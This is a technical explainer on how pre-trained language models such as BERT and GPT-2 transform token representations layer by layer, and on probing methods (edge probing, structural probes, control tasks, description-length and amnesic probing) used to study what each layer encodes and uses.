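# How representations change across the layers of pre-trained language models

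## How a transformer changes a token's vector layer by layer

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict words from their context. Most current ones are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (usually words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer changes every vector, and the model's prediction depends on the last layer's output.

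A token's representation at a given layer, also called its hidden state, is the vector the model holds for it at that layer. Researchers compare representations across layers to learn where information about grammar and meaning becomes available and how it affects the output. Much of the early work studied BERT, a model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024.

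The starting vectors come from a table with one row for each entry in the model's vocabulary, about 30,000 in BERT. BERT adds two more vectors to the token's row, one for its position in the text and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. The sum is the input embedding, or layer 0. At this stage, the word "bank" has the same token vector in a sentence about mortgages as in one about a river. Only the position and sentence vectors can differ, and neither depends on the neighbouring words.

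### Inside one layer

A layer, or transformer block, consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every token that "bank" may draw on, scales the results, and turns them into weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

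$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel (12 in BERT-base, 16 in BERT-large). Each head has its own matrices, and the heads' outputs are added together. If "grassy" gets a large weight in one head, that head copies some of the information in the vector for "grassy" into the vector for "bank". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) argues that moving information between tokens in this way is the basic function of attention heads.

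The feed-forward step treats each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. In the form that Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) give in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate vector is usually wider than the input, four times as wide in BERT. This step cannot fetch anything from other tokens. It recombines what has already arrived.

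Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many newer models use a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean.

What matters most for comparing layers is how these pieces fit together. Most newer models normalise the input to each step and then add the step's output to the vector they started from. With $h_0$ for the embedding and $h_l$ for the representations after layer $l$, the updates are

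$$u_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h_l = u_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(u_l))$$

These equations, with the layers renumbered, come from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), which gives them for the Llama and Qwen models. Each layer adds to $h_{l-1}$ without overwriting it, so the representation at any layer is the embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward steps have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that, as a result, information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

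The original BERT normalises after the addition:

$$u_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_l(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(u_l + \mathrm{FFN}_l(u_l))$$

In BERT, each normalisation rescales everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so the stream is only loosely a running sum. This older order, with normalisation after each addition, is also harder to train. Xiong and colleagues attributed this to large gradients near the output at the start of training, which require a very small initial learning rate. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that modern transformers have moved to other arrangements.

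According to *Peri-LN* (2025), the scale of the hidden states stays mostly constant through the layers when normalisation follows the addition, but can grow exponentially with depth when normalisation precedes each step. An addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so this growth may account for some of the apparent stability of representations in the upper layers of newer models.

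Some transformers carry several parallel residual streams for each token instead of one, including the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026). Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to all of them, and another matrix mixes the streams from one layer to the next. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to this design.

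### Four banks in GPT-2

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) followed the word "bank" through the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that predicts each token from the ones before it. They used independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which the distribution of vectors is far from a bell curve. People then labelled the directions after inspecting the words that scored highest on them. The labels are provisional, and some directions have none.

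The test paragraph contains the word "bank" four times. Its character, Maya, stops "at the bank" to deposit a check and later sits "on the grassy bank". She then reflects that the word has followed her all day, "first a bank" with counters and vaults, "then a bank" of earth that holds the river in place.

In the token embedding, all four vectors are identical, and their strongest components have labels such as "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place" and "Letter B". After layer 1, the lists have begun to differ. The grassy bank now has components for towns and for water, though one for security and finance is still among its top five. Finance is missing from its top five at layer 5, returns at layers 7 and 9, and is gone again at layer 11, where the list includes crouching or sitting, body movement, and areas or fields. No single "river bank" direction dominates at any point. The vector is a changing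 mixture that includes some components for grammar or position, such as one that responds to words that follow "a" and another that responds to words early in a document.

The fourth "bank" is a river bank, but its components at layer 11 include "Department" and "Investment". GPT-2 computes the vector for "bank" from that token and the ones to its left, and the text just before it mentions accounts and vaults. The words "of earth" come after "bank", so they can't affect its vector.

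BERT computes a token's vector using the words on both sides of it. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2024) tested BERT-base on short sentences with the ambiguous word in second place, such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". All the evidence about the sense of "newspaper" comes after it, so GPT-2, which uses only preceding words, would compute the same vector for "newspaper" however the sentence continued. In BERT-base, the vectors for the same word in two such sentences became less similar, most of all in the upper layers. This pattern did not hold in longer sentences where the word's position varied, so the results don't establish a particular layer at which BERT resolves a word's sense.

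### What the top layer has to produce

The difference between the two models comes from their training. BERT is a masked language model, trained to predict the original tokens at a randomly chosen 15 percent of positions from the context on both sides. A mask symbol replaces the token at 80 percent of these positions, a random token replaces it at 10 percent, and the token stays unchanged at the remaining 10 percent. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text, using the top-layer vector of a special token at the start of the input.

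GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are left-to-right language models, which learn to predict the next token at every position. Their attention gives zero weight to all later tokens, since otherwise the input would include the token being predicted. In most other respects, these models can be very similar to bidirectional ones such as BERT. According to Devlin and colleagues, BERT-base and the first GPT had nearly the same architecture apart from this restriction on attention.

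The two objectives require different outputs from the top layer. In "She sat on the grassy bank and watched the water", a left-to-right model must use the vector at "bank" to predict "and", so the identity of "bank" matters there only as far as it helps predict the next word. If BERT's training has picked that position, BERT must use the vector to predict "bank" itself. Some picked tokens appear unaltered in the input, where nothing distinguishes them from the tokens BERT doesn't have to predict, so training should favor keeping every token's identity recoverable at the top. BERT's upper layers should therefore retain more of each token's identity than those of a left-to-right model, though only measurement can confirm this.

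### Comparing models of different depth

Layer 12 is the last layer of BERT-base but only the middle of BERT-large. To compare models of different depth, researchers use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much closer a word's vectors are at each layer when the word has the same meaning than when it has two unrelated meanings. For English words, the gap was widest at layer 7 in BERT-base and layer 15 in BERT-large, which are at similar relative depths (0.58 and 0.63). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) likewise found that the most relevant layers for a range of linguistic tasks were at roughly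 the same relative depth in both models. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of one Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one and found that the maps fit best between layers at the same relative depth.

Layers at the same relative depth correspond much less closely across model families than within one. Ma and colleagues found that the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B separated English word senses best at layer 6, a relative depth of 0.19, while GPT-2 XL did so at its last layer.

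### Present, readable, used

It is tempting to say that "more information" about a sentence appears as it moves up the layers. For a layer as a whole, this cannot be right. Write $H_l$ for all the token vectors at layer $l$ together. Once training is over, $H_{l+1}$ is a fixed function of $H_l$, so two texts with identical vectors at one layer have identical vectors at every layer above it. A layer can lose a distinction between inputs, and it cannot create one. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. For any property $Y$ of the input text,

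$$I(Y;H_{l+1}) \le I(Y;H_l)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Layer 0, which in effect lists the tokens and their positions, already holds everything there is to know about the input. The model's weights do contribute knowledge, for instance that people deposit money in banks, but the weights are the same for every text and so cannot help to tell one text from another.

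At layer 0, the vector for "bank" holds little beyond the word's identity and position. Each layer updates this vector using other tokens' vectors too, so it can gain information about its surroundings at every layer. The data processing inequality therefore does not apply to a single token's vector on its own, though that vector cannot hold more information than the whole layer does.

So when some property of a text becomes easier to detect higher up, there are two possible reasons. Information may have arrived in the vector under study, or information that was there all along may have changed into a more convenient form. A small example shows the second. Suppose two numbers in the vector for "bank" encode its sense. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean a financial bank, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean a river bank. The sense is fully present, since anyone who knows the code can recover it without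 error. Yet no weighted sum of the two numbers, compared with a threshold, can separate the senses, because every such sum has the same average over the two financial pairs as over the two river pairs. A feed-forward step with two hidden units can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)$$

which is 2 for a financial bank and 0 for a river bank. If the layer adds this number to the residual stream, the simplest possible classifier can read off the sense. The vector contains no more information than before.

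This bears on the most common way to examine a layer, which is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on its frozen representations. A probe can fail because the information is in a form it can't extract, and it can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. For example, the "Letter B" component of "bank" is easy to read in GPT-2's embedding, but that doesn't show that the word's first letter affects what GPT-2 predicts next. Tenney and colleagues give both cautions about their own results.

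To find out whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers have to change the vector and watch the output. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, replaced an ambiguous word's vector in one sentence with the same word's vector from another. In GPT-2 Small, the share of the model's ten most likely next tokens that matched those for the sentence the vector came from was about a third when the swap was made in the early layers, nearly four fifths in the middle layers and about 97 percent in the late layers. The average cosine distance between the two vectors, a measure of the angle between them, rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.17 in the late layers. By this measure, the two uses of the word become somewhat more alike in the late layers,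 even though swapping their vectors there has the greatest effect on the model's predictions.

The late-layer figure is less striking than it looks, because a transformer computes its prediction at a position from the top vector there, so a swap near the top is bound to change the prediction to match. Some of the sentence pairs are also poor tests of word sense. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" are identical up to and including "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same vector there in both, and swapping them changes nothing. The middle layers are more informative, because several layers of attention to the original sentence still follow and could have undone the swap, but mostly did not.

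## Testing a layer with a trained classifier

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe to predict parts of speech from layer 6 of BERT-base. The researcher first keeps BERT's weights fixed and runs it on sentences in which people have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on, saving the layer 6 vector for each word. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, researchers often average the tokens' vectors.

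These vectors and their labels are the probe's training data. The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Here $h$ is a saved vector, and training adjusts only the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The language model stays frozen because, as Tenney and colleagues note, BERT could otherwise rearrange its representations to suit the task. The last step is to score the probe on sentences it was not trained on. Repeating these steps for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

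A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. On one dataset that Tenney and colleagues used, a probe given only layer 0, which contains no context, got 89 percent of part-of-speech tags right, so higher layers could improve only on the other 11 percent. Other common baselines are guessing the most frequent label every time and training the same probe on a network with random weights.

### Edge probing

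Many linguistic properties belong to a phrase or a pair of phrases. Edge probing puts them into one format, with one or two spans of text as the input and a label as the output. In the sentence "Maya stopped at the bank because she needed cash", the span "Maya" has the entity label "person". The pair "Maya" and "stopped" has the grammatical label "subject". The pair "Maya" and "she" has the label "true" for coreference, because both refer to the same person.

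The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, so any evidence that "Maya" is the subject of "stopped" must come from the vectors for those two words. Because spans differ in length, the probe first takes a learned weighted average of the vectors in each span. It then joins the two averages and passes them through a small neural network, which outputs the label. Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks in this format, from part of speech to coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). They scored each task with F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds.

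In edge probing, the researcher supplies the spans, so the probe has to classify the relation between two words but doesn't have to identify which words are related.

### Recovering a parse tree from distances

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a layer encodes the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. A blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was" because the chef was out of food. "Store" is four links away from "was", even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

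The structural probe looks for a linear map $B$ under which the squared distance between two words' vectors matches the number of links between the words:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

The map is needed because the vectors also encode much besides grammar, and $B$ can discard the rest. Training picks the $B$ that minimises the average error over all pairs of words in a corpus of parsed sentences:

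$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

where $\ell$ runs over the sentences, $|s_\ell|$ is the length of a sentence, and $d_{T_\ell}$ is the number of links between two words in its tree.

For a new sentence, the probe computes the distance between every pair of words. The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) finds this tree with Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a word in the tree and one outside it. If the distances were perfect, linked words would be 1 apart and all other pairs at least 2 apart, so the algorithm would return the true parse.

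These links have no direction, so a second probe learns a map $B$ under which the squared length of a word's vector, $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, matches the word's depth in the tree. The shallower of two linked words is the head, and the other word depends on it.

The distance probe recovered 82.5 percent of the links from layer 15 of BERT-large, 79.8 percent from layer 7 of BERT-base, and 77.0 percent from the first layer of ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. Linking each word to the next gives 48.9 percent, and the best baseline, an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings, gave 59.8 percent. Mapping the vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, so the tree takes up a small part of the space.

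Hewitt and Manning accepted that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors. They kept the probe simple so that a success would support the specific claim that distances in one linear projection of the space follow distances in the syntax tree. The method is still in use. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits a separate map at every layer of current language models, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each type of grammatical relation separately.

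### Summarising where a task sits

Probing each layer separately can mislead, because the evidence for a label may be spread over several layers. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, trained probes on single layers and on combinations of layers in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. At some layers the single-layer score fell while the combined score rose, which suggests that these layers made new information available but made some older information harder to read.

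Tenney and colleagues combined layers in two ways. In scalar mixing, the probe receives a weighted sum of a token's vectors from all layers:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{l=0}^{L}s_l\,h_i^{(l)},\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(a)$$

The numbers $a_0,\dots,a_L$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ are learned together with the probe, separately for each task. The softmax makes the weights $s_l$ positive and makes them sum to one. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

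$$\bar{E}_s=\sum_{l=0}^{L}l\,s_l$$

The other method, cumulative scoring, trains a series of probes. Probe $P^{(l)}$ can mix layers 0 to $l$ and nothing above them. The gain from layer $l$ is the improvement over the previous probe, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta_l=\mathrm{Score}(P^{(l)})-\mathrm{Score}(P^{(l-1)}),\qquad \bar{E}_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L}l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}$$

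The following invented numbers describe one task in a model with three layers above the embedding.

| Layer | Mixing weight | Cumulative score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60 | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 80 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 82 | 2 |

The centre of gravity is $0(0.1)+1(0.2)+2(0.4)+3(0.3)=1.9$. The expected layer is $(1\cdot15+2\cdot5+3\cdot2)/(15+5+2)=31/22$, or about 1.4.

The expected layer is lower than the centre of gravity because a gain counts only what a layer adds to those below it. Layer 1 has a fifth of the mixing weight but accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement, since many examples are easy and need only a little context. By layer 2, the vectors may hold the same information in a cleaner form, along with what the harder examples need. If so, a probe with access to every layer will draw mostly on layer 2, although layer 2 adds only five points.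 In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains for many tasks in layers 1 to 7 and the largest weights in layers 9 to 20. They attributed the early gains to shortcuts based on shallow statistics. The expected layer also leaves out layer 0, but this doesn't explain the gap, because leaving layer 0 out of the centre of gravity would raise it to 2.1.

Neither number necessarily identifies a layer where anything special happens. In BERT-large, the centre of gravity is 12 both when layers 0 to 24 have equal weights and when the weights peak sharply at layer 12. De Vries and colleagues point out that the centre matches the peak only if the weights roughly form a bell curve. Tenney and colleagues also report how far the weights are from uniform to distinguish these cases.

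An extra layer can also make a probe overfit, in which case its gain is negative. If the example had a layer 4 that lowered the score from 82 to 80, the expected layer would fall to 23/20, or 1.15. Each weight multiplies a vector, so a layer with longer vectors contributes more to the sum at the same weight. The weights of low and high layers are therefore not directly comparable in newer models, where vectors can grow much longer with depth.

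### Control tasks

All these scores depend on the probe as well as on the layer. If the vectors preserve the words of the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They assigned each word a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag for every occurrence, so "bank" might always be labelled an adverb. These labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

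On the first layer of ELMo, with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences, the results were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it could also memorise nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had organised its vectors by part of speech. Smaller hidden layers reliably reduced this memorisation, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most common safeguard at the time, did not.

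Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. Since that identity is a strong clue to part of speech, the first layer's small lead may not come from a better representation of grammar.

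Selectivity alone is a poor basis for choosing a probe. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, a network with one hidden layer reached 92.3 percent and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0 percent. The network's selectivity was slightly negative, but its extra accuracy may reflect information that the simpler probe cannot extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object more generally that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe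 alone. This assumption is doubtful because the vector usually encodes which word it belongs to, and the random tag depends only on the word.

A control task is most useful when it isolates a particular shortcut, such as word identity or position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from written-out reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B would succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

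### How hard the information is to extract

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more basic objection. If probing is meant to measure how much information a representation $R$ holds about a property $T$, then the quantity of interest is the mutual information

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. A probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate. On this view there is no reason to prefer simple probes, and no difference between learning the task and finding the information.

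If a probe is meant to measure how much information about syntax BERT's representations hold, the answer is known in advance. By the data-processing inequality, they can't hold more than the sentence itself, and they hold exactly as much if different sentences always give different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English rather than of BERT. This argument assumes that vectors have unlimited precision, in which case even one token's vector identifies the whole sentence.

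Pimentel and colleagues used real probes and limited data to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. They estimated how much information each model's vectors contain about part of speech, and the estimate for BERT was higher in only 5 of 11 languages. In Turkish, it was lower by 4.2 percent of the total uncertainty. Under the paper's assumptions, BERT's vectors cannot actually contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. The estimated difference is accurate only if both probes come equally close to the best possible prediction, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also notes, and here they evidently did not. For grammatical relations, the estimate for BERT was higher in all 11 languages, with the largest difference, about 12 percent, in English.

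Pimentel and colleagues concluded that research should turn to how easily a probe can extract information, but left open how to define ease. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a definition based on data compression. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe, a label to which it gives probability 0.5 takes one bit to send, and a label to which it gives probability 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

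One solution, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for the labels, the positions $t_i$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1 percent of the data. The code is short if a probe predicts well after a few examples. The alternative, a variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

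$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The first term measures how far training has moved the distribution over weights, $\beta$, from a starting distribution, $\alpha$. Learning a simple rule moves it only a little, so this code is short when a simple probe is enough.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The online code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

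| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Eight of ten probe designs at this layer were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten produced a shorter code for the real tags. Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly. In a second part-of-speech experiment, replacing the weights of ELMo's upper layers with random ones lowered accuracy at layer 1 only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, but made the code 53 percent longer.

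Layer 1 ranks first by code length, but layer 2 ranks first by selectivity. Both rankings can be right because the two measures treat word identity differently. The code length for the real tags measures the total effort of reading them by any route, including word identity, whereas selectivity subtracts what a probe can achieve through word identity alone. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random ones would also put layer 2 ahead. Which layer represents part of speech best therefore depends on whether the researcher decides to count word identity. Code length still depends on the probe, since Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on its form and how to train it.

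### Whether the model uses the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT-base uses the properties that probes can read from its vectors. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on from every vector, and repeated this with a new probe each time until no linear probe did clearly better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the model could still predict words.

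Removing any directions from the vectors could hurt prediction, so a control experiment removed the same number of random directions. The results below are for the top layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
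| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the information, and phrase boundaries are the clearest example. A probe detected them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, against about 59 percent for guessing, but removing this information from the top layer did not hurt word prediction. The model may still use it in lower layers, because this test covers only the step from the top layer to the predicted word.

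Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties (a rank correlation of 0.085). That result is fragile because the raw accuracies are not comparable. Always guessing the most common label is 86 percent accurate for named entities but 11 percent accurate for grammatical relations. If the properties are ranked instead by how much the probe improves on guessing, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy is about 0.77. Both correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only six properties.

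The removal method has its own weaknesses. To remove grammatical relations, it took out 738 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional vectors. It also removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers can partly rebuild the property. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-tag part of speech at one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and both sets of part-of-speech tags. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two results gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. They then tried two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per label,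 the line from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For grammatical relations, each method had to remove 41 directions.

After mean projection, word accuracy fell to 79.5 percent for grammatical relations, 65.4 percent for the 45 tags and 86.9 percent for the 12 tags. Removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94 percent each time. LEACE gave the same pattern with smaller losses. BERT seems to use all three properties, but removing grammatical relations lowers its accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 points in the original experiment.

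In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with higher syntax probe scores are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tested the same models on pairs of sentences such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes if it assigns the correct version a higher probability. Across the whole test set, none of the three probe scores significantly predicted how often a model passed. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words such as "herself" with their antecedents showed a significant link, and a control probe trained on word meaning showed a similar link.

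The models compared all did fairly well, with average scores within roughly ten points of each other, so a probe had little variation to explain. The comparison also involved no intervention, and a model could rely on its syntax representations even if their quality did not predict its score. The results within each model are harder to dismiss. For difficult sentence pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe had recovered the link that the grammar depends on, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". The probe's success at finding this link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40 to 60 percent of cases.

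## The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

Many older language-processing systems analysed a sentence in stages, each using the output of the one before. This design, called the classical pipeline, starts with the part of speech of each word, goes on to the grammatical structure of the sentence, and ends with questions of meaning, such as who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing. The pipeline claim is that BERT's layers resolve these tasks in the same order, although nobody trained BERT to perform any of them.

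Most of the evidence comes from the eight edge-probing tasks that Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) assembled from existing datasets for *What do you learn from context?*

| Task | What the probe has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The grammatical class of a word | "brand" is a noun |
| Constituents | The type of a phrase | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Dependencies | The grammatical relation between two words | "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" |
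| Named entities | The kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organisation |
| Semantic roles | The part someone or something plays in an event | Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and a later "it" |
| Semantic proto-roles | Finer properties of a participant | Whether Mary was aware of the pushing |
| Relation classification | The real-world relation between two things | Work is Mary's destination in "Mary is walking to work" |

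The pipeline claim covers the first six rows, in roughly that order. It gives proto-roles and relations no place of their own.

The classical pipeline was always somewhat looser than its name suggests. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) points out that the pioneers of machine translation preferred to carry ambiguities forward rather than settle them at each stage. The strict version dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its proponents were soon describing it as a convenient abstraction. A model that makes early guesses and revises them later could still resemble the process many linguists had in mind.

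### An order by depth

The idea that deeper layers capture more complex linguistic information came from work on earlier models. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) compared a four-layer recurrent network, a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Each learned to predict words from the text before them and, separately, from the text after them.

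In all three models, a linear probe for part of speech did best near the bottom, at the first layer of the recurrent network, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. A linear probe for phrase types did best at the same layer or a higher one. Its F1 score was close to 80 percent at the best layer of each model, compared with 18.1 percent with GloVe, an older set of word vectors that do not change with context.

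Peters and colleagues tested coreference without training a probe. For each of 904 sentences with a pronoun such as "it", they looked at the preceding nouns that matched the pronoun in number and chose the one whose vector was most similar to the pronoun's. This method worked best with vectors from layers near the top of each model, where it found the right noun 52 to 57 percent of the time. Always choosing the first noun that matched in number was correct 47 percent of the time.

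The three tests are not fully comparable, because a trained probe can ignore information irrelevant to its task, while similarity depends on everything in the vectors. Peters and colleagues found that local syntax was the strongest signal in the vectors and had to subtract part of it to get their best results. A trained probe might therefore have found coreference at lower layers than the similarity test did.

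Tenney and colleagues reported that two measures, centre of gravity and expected layer, gave the same order of tasks in BERT-large: part of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. ELMo did not, because its first recurrent layer was the most useful one for every task, though it has only two such layers and so could show little ordering.

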